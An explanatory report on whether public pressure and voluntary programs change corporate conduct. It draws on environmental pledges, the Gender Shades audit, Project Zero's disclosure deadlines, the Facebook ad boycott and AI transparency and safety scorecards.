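The EPA's 33/50 program, launched in 1991, was named for its goal of cutting emissions of the 17 chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, compared with 1988. The agency eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. Companies that joined had to describe how they would reduce their emissions, but they didn't have to set numerical targets and could drop out without penalty. The EPA offered technical help and public recognition, though there was little recognition. Innes and Sam remark that even a researcher had to work to find out which companies had joined.

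The national goal was met a year early, but so many companies were cutting emissions that this is weak evidence of the program's effect. Innes and Sam tried to isolate that effect in a sample of 319 manufacturers. They modeled which companies would join, then used the result to correct for unobserved traits that might make a company more likely both to join and to cut pollution. They estimate that joining reduced emissions by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level, with most of the reduction in the first year.

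Innes and Sam also found that companies may have had a more tangible reason to join. By 1995, participants were 44 percent less likely to face enforcement action than if they had not joined, and they were inspected less often, although the EPA had said they would get no such relief. Companies that had recently been in trouble with regulators were also more likely to join, presumably because they had the most to gain. If this is right, 33/50 was partly an unofficial bargain, and its success is weak evidence of what a request alone can do.

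Other economists doubt that the program reduced emissions. *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) attributes the decline to a trend that would have continued without the program. Their later study, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011), looked at 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined. Only some of the facilities made their own commitment to the program, and they gained little by doing so because the parent company got the public credit either way. Emissions fell, but the commitments did not contribute to the decline.

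This clever comparison could still miss a real effect. A chief executive who had signed the pledge might have told every facility to cut its emissions, including those that never contacted the EPA. The program would then have worked, even though the two groups of facilities looked the same. The study shows convincingly that a facility's own promise made little difference, but not that the whole program failed.

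More recent work suggests that the average combines two opposite responses. Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, start from the idea that joining a program improves a company's reputation but exposes it to accusations of greenwashing if it does nothing. A heavily scrutinized company therefore has to follow through, while one that nobody watches can take the credit without changing its conduct.

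Data on 8,670 plants in Penn State's *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact* fit this account. Participants and nonparticipants had similar emissions on average. Major polluters that joined reduced their emissions compared with those that stayed out, but smaller polluters that joined did not, and some increased theirs. The researchers infer that large polluters were under more scrutiny, which is plausible, but large polluters may also have had more cheap ways to cut emissions, such as fixing leaks, if they had never tried before.

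### The chemical industry polices itself

The American chemical industry adopted its own program, Responsible Care, after the Bhopal disaster badly damaged public trust in it. Its main trade association required members to follow codes of practice in areas such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals and talking to neighbors. For more than a decade, however, members assessed their own compliance and did not have to let outsiders check it.

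King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. Members were dirtier to begin with, and after the program started they improved, if anything, more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox think the program attracted companies that wanted its good reputation, and that other members had no effective way to punish those that did little to earn it.

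Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reported a worse result in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Allowing for the possibility that dirtier companies were more likely to join, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16 percent compared with similar plants. Emissions in the whole sample were falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equaled roughly four years' progress. One possible reason is that membership reassured regulators and neighbors enough that they stopped watching.

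But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, a companion study by the same two economists, found that membership substantially reduced accidents. A company that has an explosion loses equipment, production and perhaps workers, and the rest of the industry suffers from the publicity. Routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract little attention. Companies may therefore follow the parts of a voluntary code that protect their own operations and neglect the parts that protect only the public.

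### Tax havens and bad ratings

A British tax campaign shows that pressuring companies to disclose information can sometimes change their other conduct too. British law required companies to list all their subsidiaries, including any in tax havens, but the authorities did little to enforce it. In 2010 the charity ActionAid discovered and publicized that about half of the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, had not published full lists. *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior* (Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde, 2016) compared these companies with the FTSE 100 companies that had already complied.

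The companies that ActionAid had exposed published their lists of subsidiaries. They also used fewer subsidiaries in tax havens and paid more tax, relative to the comparison group, although the disclosure law didn't require either. Presumably, some tax arrangements were worthwhile only while they were secret. Anger about corporate tax avoidance was growing in Britain at the time, but it affected both groups. A more serious concern is that the companies that concealed their subsidiaries may have started with more aggressive tax arrangements, and so had more room to scale them back.

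Ratings put similar pressure on companies by exposing how they compare with their peers. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied what happened when KLD, an agency that rated companies' social and environmental records for investors, extended its coverage to several hundred more companies. Those that received poor environmental ratings then reduced their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. KLD made the decision to expand, so these were not companies that had sought a rating because they were planning to improve.

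Companies responded most strongly if they were in heavily regulated industries or could improve cheaply, as the decision rule given earlier would predict. A rating may therefore have the least effect on companies whose problems are the most expensive to fix.

Chatterji and Toffel could use numerical Inventory data to check whether the companies had actually become cleaner. A researcher with only the ratings might have mistaken better paperwork for better conduct. Any rating also draws attention to what it covers. Cohen imagines a company that emits a little of a carcinogen and a lot of a chemical that damages the ozone layer. If a disclosure program highlights carcinogens, the company may spend its limited budget on reducing the carcinogen, even though it is the smaller problem.

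### Why did some efforts work better than others?

The table compares the main cases. The contrast between the OSHA releases and Responsible Care is suggestive, but the cases are too few and differ in too many ways to prove which differences mattered.

| Case | Standard | Who checked | Who could respond | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA press releases | Detailed safety rules | Government inspectors | Workers, customers, OSHA | 73 percent fewer violations at nearby workplaces |
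| Toxics Release Inventory | Duty to report, no limit on most emissions | Mostly the factories | Investors, neighbors, state regulators | Large fall in emissions, with disputed causes |
| 33/50 | National goal, no required company target | Mostly the factories | The EPA; few others knew who had joined | Disputed, with cuts mainly at large polluters |
| Responsible Care | General codes of practice | The members | Other members | More pollution but fewer accidents |
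| UK subsidiary lists | Legal duty to publish a full list | Anyone who read the accounts | Campaigners, journalists, officials | Full lists and higher tax payments |

A clear standard makes it hard for a company to argue that it has already complied. A guardrail is either there or missing, and a list of subsidiaries is either complete or not. By contrast, a chemical company could believe it was following a pollution-prevention code while its emissions rose.

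Someone outside the company also has to check. OSHA's inspectors did this, and ActionAid only had to read the published accounts. The Toxics Release Inventory falls in between, because factories supply their own figures but are legally required to report them. Economists used its data to discover that Responsible Care had failed to reduce pollution, which they could not have learned from the members' own assessments.

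Even good information achieves little unless it reaches people who can use it. OSHA's press releases had no measurable effect where unions were weak, and in China, many violations continued after emissions data went online, until citizens complained publicly. Bui and Mayer found that declines in reported emissions had no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts, so homebuyers either didn't understand the inventory or didn't care.

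Free riders are a particular problem for pledges because a company can gain from a program's reputation without contributing to it. Neither 33/50 nor Responsible Care did much to punish members that ignored their promises. Large polluters in 33/50 may have behaved better because outsiders were watching them, in which case public scrutiny partly replaced a formal penalty. Such scrutiny is likely to work only on companies the public has heard of.

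### How much of this applies to AI?

Frontier developers are among the most closely watched companies in the world, so they can't easily join a pledge and then ignore it without anyone noticing. In this respect they resemble the large polluters in 33/50 more than the small ones. Their researchers might also use bad publicity much as well-organized workers did after an OSHA press release.

Only some requests to AI developers have clear standards. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, or released a system card on the same day as a model. These requests resemble ActionAid's demand for a list of subsidiaries, and the evidence gives some reason to expect publicity to work on them. It is much harder to judge whether a developer has tested a model thoroughly enough or has adequate safeguards, because experts disagree about what would count. A developer can therefore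 dispute criticism on those grounds more easily than a poultry plant owner can dispute that guardrails are missing.

Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Outsiders can test a model once it is public, but they usually depend on the developer for information about models still in training or used only inside the company. A scorecard built from published documents therefore shares the Toxics Release Inventory's weakness of relying on companies' own reports. It also lacks a common unit like the inventory's pounds of a chemical, because two developers may use different tests for the same dangerous capability and report the results on different scales.

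Cohen noticed two gaps in environmental disclosure that are likely to be worse in AI. The EPA could take up to 18 months to release its figures, so some were out of date by then, and even current figures covered only past emissions. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and the worry is often about the next one. The inventory also left out many sources of pollution, so a company could look cleaner by moving a dirty process to a supplier. Similarly, if outsiders judged a developer only on the models it released, it could look safer by keeping a risky model for internal use.

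Publishing more would help, but it has drawbacks. An official at one company told Cohen that he had used public environmental data to reconstruct its production process to within a few percentage points. AI developers can raise a similar concern about rivals, and can add that a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon might help someone build one. Independent inspectors with confidential access could check such claims without publishing everything, as OSHA's inspectors do when they enter a factory.

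The large multiplier in the OSHA study is unlikely to carry over to frontier developers. Publicity about one may still warn the others, but there are only a few of them, not hundreds.

The largest difference is what the companies would have to give up. In the measured successes, companies repaired hazards, cut emissions where this was fairly cheap, or paid somewhat more tax. None of these studies tested whether publicity could persuade a company to withhold its most important product while competitors sold theirs. The Responsible Care results are mildly encouraging about precautions against accidents that would hurt the developer itself, such as the theft of a valuable model, but discouraging about risks that fall mainly on other people, where a developer loses less by neglecting its promises.

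## Has public pressure changed technology companies' products?

Public pressure has changed technology companies' products most clearly when it concerned a specific fault that they could fix without giving up much business. Facial analysis software became more accurate for darker-skinned women after researchers published its error rates, and software companies seem to fix security flaws faster when someone has promised to publish the details. In 2020 more than 1,000 advertisers boycotted Facebook to seek broad changes in how it handled hate, but they achieved much less.

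### An audit of facial analysis software

Joy Buolamwini started the Gender Shades project in 2016 as her master's thesis at MIT. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, her own trouble with face detection systems prompted the project. She and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The photographs showed members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

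Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* gives overall accuracy rates of 87.9 percent for IBM, 90 percent for Megvii and 93.7 percent for Microsoft. But the products made mistakes on 21 to 35 percent of darker-skinned women and on fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru announced their results in stages, following a procedure from computer security. In December 2017 they sent each company the paper with the company names removed, to give it time to respond. In February 2018 they published the names, and *The New York Times* covered the story. Naming three competitors at once gave each a reason not to be the last to improve. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

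*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
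| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The named companies' error rates fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM halved its error rate, and the other two companies cut theirs by about 90%.

Amazon and Kairos are an imperfect control group. Nobody had tested them on these photographs in 2017, so they might have been improving too. The researchers also chose them for particular reasons, adding Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos evidently knew about the problem and still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women, which might mean that being named matters or only that a small company needed longer to fix its software.

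Two other facts make it more likely that the audit caused the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and companies seldom give outsiders that much credit. Amazon also released an update after the second audit named it, according to *Saving Face* (2020).

Amazon disputed the criticism. In January 2019, Matt Wood, who ran AI products in its cloud computing division, objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses traits such as gender, when the public was worried about facial recognition, which matches one face to another. He also said they had used an old version of the software and ignored the 99 percent confidence threshold that Amazon recommended to police.

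Wood was right that the two tasks are different, but similar errors occur in both. Later in 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested 189 face-matching algorithms, none of them Amazon's. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

The confidence threshold greatly affects the measured error rate. Buolamwini and Raji found that IBM's software had an error rate of 17 percent for darker-skinned women. IBM reported 3.5 percent on its own copy of the test because it counted only answers in which the software was at least 99 percent confident. Leaving out the uncertain answers is reasonable if customers leave them out too, but the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, told journalists that it didn't use a threshold.

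More seriously, companies may fix only what auditors test. *Saving Face* reports that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly audited both of them. The repairs also created problems for other people. To make its software less biased, IBM assembled a collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

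### Selling facial recognition to the police

Civil rights groups, some shareholders and dozens of AI researchers asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police. Amazon refused throughout 2018 and 2019, but it updated the software during that time.

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a police officer, three companies changed their facial recognition policies within four days. IBM left the general facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to American police departments until Congress regulated the technology. Gender Shades had given campaigners good evidence two years earlier, so the protests explain the timing much better than the paper does.

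Amazon may also have given up fairly little. Washington County was paying it only a few dollars a month, so the main loss was the chance of larger contracts later.

The companies have kept these promises in part. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft went further in 2022, announcing that it would retire features that guess a person's gender, age and emotions, including the gender classifier that Gender Shades had audited. But in 2023 journalists reported that IBM had signed a contract with the British government for a biometric system that would include face matching. Meanwhile, American police could buy facial recognition from specialist companies such as Clearview AI, which had made no such promise.

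### Deadlines for fixing security flaws

There is much more data on the effects of threatened publicity in computer security. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually reports it privately to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. Under the older custom, the researcher then kept quiet until the vendor released a fix, so a vendor that took a year suffered little for the delay. Under a deadline, the researcher instead promises to publish the details on a fixed date, whether or not a fix exists.

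This is an especially forceful kind of impure moral suasion. No law requires the vendor to meet the deadline, but missing it would embarrass the vendor and expose its customers to attackers who know how to break in. Some vendors have always disliked the threat because it works partly by putting at risk the people it is meant to protect.

The best-known disclosure deadline is set by Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google that started work in 2014. It gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The team had seen vendors respond slowly to private requests. Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, recalled that some fixes took more than six months when the team started, and reported that vendors met the deadline for 97.7 percent of its reports in 2019. Project Zero (2019) reported that by the middle of that year it had published only 60 of more than 1,900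 flaws before they were fixed.

Google (2015) announced that vendors had fixed 85 percent of 154 flaws within 90 days, and 95 percent of those reported and fixed since the previous October. The second figure leaves out the slowest cases because it counts only flaws that were both reported and fixed in the about four and a half months between the start of October and mid-February.

Project Zero has also given every vendor a deadline, so we can't tell from its records how fast vendors would have fixed flaws without one. In a 2010 paper, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang came closer to an answer by comparing flaws from the early 2000s that had become public with flaws that only the vendor knew about. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

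Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed the same researchers' data and found that vendors took longer to fix publicly disclosed flaws, probably because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors dealt with those first. After allowing for severity, the blog concluded that private reports took about 35 percent longer to fix, and that publicity made little difference for the most severe flaws. The 35 percent estimate deserves little weight, because the model explained only about 15 percent of the variation and the blog's description of its variables suggests that the effect may run in the opposite direction.

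### Do rivals make vendors faster?

Many programs share code, so one flaw can affect several vendors. When the first vendor releases a fix, attackers can study it and work out how to attack the others' products, which puts pressure on the other vendors to release their own fixes sooner. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) estimated that this threat brought fixes forward by about 24 days, and that competition for customers, who can compare how quickly similar products are fixed, brought them forward by 52 days. The published version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), also found that vendors responded both to direct rivals and to companies in other markets that shared the flaw.

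Competition helped here because a vendor that fixes a flaw quickly loses no sales to slower rivals and may gain some. In the earlier example of a developer asked to pause its next model, competition was instead the main reason to refuse.

More rivals don't always produce faster fixes, though. Arrah-Marie Jo studied web browsers, which are free, so companies compete for users on quality and earn their money from advertising. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, models how much security each company provides as

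s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

where n is the number of companies, B is the share of users who would never switch browser, a is the revenue from each user and φ reflects the cost of security. A monopolist provides none, because its users have nowhere to go. Security is highest with two companies and then declines, since each company in a crowded market can win fewer users by improving. Security also falls as B rises, so a company with many loyal users can afford to be slow.

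Jo then tested the model on 586 browser flaws from 2007 to 2016. Companies fixed flaws faster when the market was more concentrated, but this advantage shrank when one company was too dominant. A later version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), reached the same conclusion with data from 2009 to 2018. Jo's results are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues, because they counted companies that shared a flaw, while Jo measured how concentrated a single market was.

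### AI and the shrinking deadline

Vendors still meet most of Project Zero's deadlines, though less reliably than in 2019. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 46 flaws reported in 2026 whose 90-day deadlines had passed by November 3. Vendors fixed 37 of them on time and three late, and had not fixed the other six. Google missed six of the nine deadlines, all for flaws in its Pixel phones and Android software, while other vendors met 33 of their 36. Project Zero is Google's own team, but the public pressure it creates has evidently not made Google fix its flaws on time consistently.

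For flaws reported in the second half of 2025, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* shows 24 fixes within the 90-day deadline and nine more in the following two weeks, when vendors could still ask for a grace period. Microsoft released several of its fixes on day 95. This timing suggests that vendors plan around the deadline, which is some evidence that it affects them.

Project Zero has since announced, in November 2026, that it would cut its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, with no grace period (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). AI has made it much easier for several people to find the same flaw, so keeping a flaw secret protects users less than it did. In one recent case, a second researcher independently reported a flaw nine hours after the first. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. Project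 Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

Vendors raised two objections that apply to moral suasion more generally. One was that a very short deadline would make them fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones that others had found. This is much the same problem as companies improving only the task an auditor tests. The other was that vendors who couldn't meet a deadline might stop trying, which Silvanovich gives as a reason for shortening it gradually.

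A deadline also has to be believable. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records only five exceptions in 12 years, so a vendor has little reason to expect an exception. Few campaigners can make such a credible threat, because most depend on journalists, customers or officials to carry it out.

### The advertising boycott of Facebook

In June 2020 a coalition that included the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP and Color of Change asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook in July. The campaign, called Stop Hate for Profit, accused Facebook of profiting from racism and incitement on its platform. The campaign made ten demands, including that Facebook appoint a senior executive with civil rights expertise, submit to regular independent audits of hate and misinformation, refund advertisers whose ads had appeared beside material it later removed, take down groups devoted to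 white supremacy and violent conspiracies, and stop exempting politicians from fact-checking.

More than 1,000 companies took part, including Unilever, Verizon and Ford. Coca-Cola and Starbucks suspended their social media advertising without formally joining. On June 26, as the largest companies announced their decisions, Facebook's shares fell by 8 percent, reducing its market value by about $56 billion. The share price recovered within two weeks.

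The boycott barely affected Facebook's revenue. The company reported that its advertising sales in the first three weeks of July grew at about the same rate as in the previous quarter, roughly 10 percent a year. Its revenue for July to September was $21.5 billion, 22 percent more than a year earlier. The pandemic was pushing shops online, so sales might have grown faster without the boycott, but the participants made up too little of Facebook's business to make much difference. *The New York Times*, using estimates from the research company Pathmatics, reported that nine of Facebook's 100 largest advertisers had publicly joined and cut their July spending from about $26 million to $0.5 million. That reduction was about 0.4 percent of Facebook's average monthly revenue that summer. The company had more than 9 million advertisers, most of them small businesses that depended on it to find customers.

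Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Facebook, reportedly told staff that he wouldn't change its policies over a threat to a small part of its revenue. He also said the advertisers who had left would soon be back, and most of them were.

Facebook made some concessions. It agreed to an outside audit of the controls that keep ads away from harmful material, began labeling posts that broke its rules but that it left up because it considered them newsworthy, and banned a network linked to the violent "boogaloo" movement. It also created the position of vice president for civil rights, a step below the top-level position the campaign wanted. In October it banned Holocaust denial. But it kept the exemption for politicians. After meeting Zuckerberg in July, the organizers complained that he had attempted to address only one of their ten demands.

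It is especially hard to know how many of these concessions the boycott produced, because Facebook faced several pressures at once and there was no second Facebook to compare it with. The company had commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors made similar criticisms and some of the same recommendations in their final report, published during the boycott. An election was also approaching, and Facebook's own staff had protested in June over its handling of posts by President Donald Trump.

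### Why was Facebook harder to move?

Cost explains part of the difference. Correcting a biased classifier takes new data and some engineering, and it makes the product more accurate and easier to sell. Fixing a security flaw is a routine expense. Removing hateful groups from a platform with billions of users takes continuous work by moderators and may drive away heavy users.

Success was also harder to define for the demands on Facebook. Researchers could run the same photographs through a new version of IBM's software, and anyone can check whether a fix arrived within 90 days. Some of the demands on Facebook were just as clear, such as ending the exemption for politicians, but Facebook refused that one. Stating a demand clearly makes a refusal easier to see without reducing what the company would give up by complying.

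The boycott was also a weaker threat than it appeared, because most participants had promised to stay away for only a month and Facebook could wait for it to end. Project Zero, by contrast, renews its threat with every new bug report.

Perhaps the most important difference is that Facebook faced moral pressure from both sides. Hardly anyone campaigns for less accurate software or slower security fixes, but many conservatives believed, on moral grounds too, that Facebook already removed too much content. In January 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that the company, by then called Meta, would end its American fact-checking program and relax its rules on hateful speech. He presented the decision as a return to free expression.

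Advertiser boycotts have since become riskier to organize. In 2024 the social network X, formerly Twitter, sued an advertisers' alliance that set standards for where ads should appear, accusing it of an illegal boycott. The alliance closed within days. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission approved the merger of Omnicom and Interpublic, two of the world's largest advertising groups, on condition that they not agree with others to withhold advertising from platforms because of the platforms' political views.

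## Do scorecards change what AI developers disclose?

Scorecards have led AI developers to disclose more, but the gains have been uneven and some haven't lasted. The best evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard on which the average company scored 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses improved the most. The best-known frontier developers improved only modestly in 2024, and all of them scored lower in 2025.

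### How the Transparency Index works

In October 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT began scoring companies that build foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) states that the researchers aimed to encourage developers to share more information, so they intended the index as moral suasion as well as measurement.

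The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. About a third concern what goes into a model, such as its training data, the people paid to prepare that data, and computing power. Another third concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and the tests the company ran. The rest concern how people use the model and what the company does about misuse. Two researchers score each indicator independently and settle disagreements by discussion. Companies see their scores before publication and can contest them.

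A point means only that a company has disclosed something. A developer that disclosed weak safety testing could outscore a careful one that published nothing.

For the first edition the team searched for whatever ten companies had already made public. Meta came first with 54 points.

### Why did scores rise in 2024?

Six months later, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, kept the same 100 indicators but asked 19 companies to report on each one themselves, and 14 agreed.

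On average, these companies released new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to their scores, or about two-thirds of the 21-point rise. Without it, the average score would have been about 44. The rest of the rise may reflect facts that were already public but that the researchers missed in 2023, or the different mix of companies.

Some of the new information was substantial. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its first model card for its flagship model and gained 50 points. OpenAI gained one point, for explaining that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting AI-generated content.

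Bommasani and colleagues also compared newcomers with companies that had been scored before, as the repeat audit of facial analysis software had done. In that audit, the companies already named did much better than newcomers. But the six newcomers here averaged 57.5 points, only one point less than the eight companies with a score from 2023.

This suggests that a bad score in 2023 mattered less than being asked to fill in a report in 2024, since both groups were asked and both responded. But the comparison is weak because the newcomers had volunteered and could see how others had scored in the first edition.

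The companies were most forthcoming where openness had few downsides for them. Twelve of the 14 described their model's risks, but only five reported an evaluation of unintentional harm and four an evaluation of deliberate misuse. Scores for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20 to 7 percent, probably because the data may contain copyrighted or illegal material. Companies that declined to answer sometimes cited lawsuits or trade secrets. In other cases they didn't have the information, or would have needed approval from lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives. A scorecard may help with this last problem by giving someone inside the company a reason to collect the answers.

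### How much of the 2025 fall was real?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered 13 companies, nine of which also had a score from 2024. The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, mostly because the set of companies scored had changed.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Filed its own report in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | Yes |
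| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | No |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Yes |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Yes |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Yes |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | No |

These nine companies fell by about 6 points on average, from 55.3 to 49.2. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged only 21.5 and pulled the overall figure down by another 8.5 points. The last 2.6 points came from the departure of five companies that had averaged about 63 points in 2024. So

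17.2 = 6.1 (same companies) + 8.5 (newcomers) + 2.6 (departures)

Even the 6-point fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers also rewrote the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and many of the others became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Falls of 2 to 9 points, like those at Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs, could easily come from the stricter indicators.

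Participation fell too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to file reports, down from 74 percent. The researchers compiled reports for six companies that hadn't filed, and those six averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the seven that had. Companies that don't file are probably more secretive anyway, but the gap was much smaller on six indicators that anyone could check from public material, where filers averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. Not filing may therefore explain much of Mistral's 37-point fall. The researchers also switched from an open-weight Mistral model, which anyone could download, to one that wasn't open-weight, and developers of open-weight models tend to score higher.

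Meta's 29-point fall is better evidence of a real decline in disclosure, because Meta did file a report and scored lower in all three parts of the index. It published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model, and stopped disclosing how many chips it had used for training. OpenAI fell by 14 points. It named Microsoft as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but declined to name anyone in 2025, and it became vaguer about how it enforces its rules against misuse. The companies had previously published this information, so a stricter index can't fully explain their lower scores.

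Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four frontier developers with scores from all three years, averaged about 45 points in 2023, 52 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Their rise in 2024 was only a third of the rise in the overall average. Their 2025 average was lower than their 2023 average, though the 2025 test was harder.

The index still prompted some disclosure in 2025. After seeing their initial scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft. Most signatories of an earlier pledge to the US government had published nothing on that subject. Wan and colleagues partly credit the index for the new disclosures.

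### Avoiding last place

Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five received between 31 and 46 points, well below the leaders but above the worst performers. The researchers suggest that large developers want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

This is plausible, because a journalist may well write about a famous company that comes last, but few people would probably choose a chatbot because its maker came fourth instead of seventh. It also fits the decision rule given earlier, since once a company is safely in the middle, disclosing more prevents no further loss.

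The pattern has exceptions, though. DeepSeek isn't a member of the forum and filed no report, yet it scored 32, one point more than Meta. xAI tied for last place with 14 points, so at least one prominent developer was willing to accept a very low ranking. The five members might also score alike because they have similar secrets to protect. Anthropic cited proprietary information on 27 indicators, and Google declined to disclose information on 30. Google argued that detailed figures on computing power could help competitors and people with bad intentions work out how it builds its models.

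Customers probably explain more of the variation in scores. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of companies that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and testing. Several companies told the researchers in 2024 that they took part because their customers wanted to know more. IBM, which scored 95, advertises its models as trustworthy enough for business use, so a high score helps it sell them. A high score is less useful to OpenAI and Meta because most of their hundreds of millions of users will never read a transparency report.

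### Grading safety instead of transparency

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on what they do about risk as well as what they publish. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies from A to F. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from published documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Outside experts, seven in the latest edition, then grade each company in the domains they know best, and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Each domain grade is the average of the experts' grades, and the overall grade is the average of the six domain grades.

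Having a panel of experts assign the grades lets them judge questions that a yes-or-no indicator would miss, such as whether a company's tests were any good. It also makes changes in grades harder to interpret, since a different panel might weigh the same facts differently. The institute admits that it can't independently verify what companies tell it.

The institute's campaigning also affects some of the indicators. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably do neither without being any less safe. But these are two of 37 indicators, and people outside the institute award the grades.

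The first edition, in 2024, gave Anthropic a C, Meta an F, and the other four companies D+ or lower. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told *IEEE Spectrum* that the purpose was "not to shame anybody" (quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*), but publishing an F probably does shame the company that receives it. The table compares the two latest editions, using domain grades from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) for the earlier one.

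| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Information sharing, Winter 2025 | Information sharing, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | A- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | B | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C | B- |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D+ | D |
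| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | C | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | C- | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Not graded | D- |

Six of the eight companies in both editions did worse in Summer 2026 on information sharing, the domain closest to disclosure. The other two, Google DeepMind and Meta, improved.

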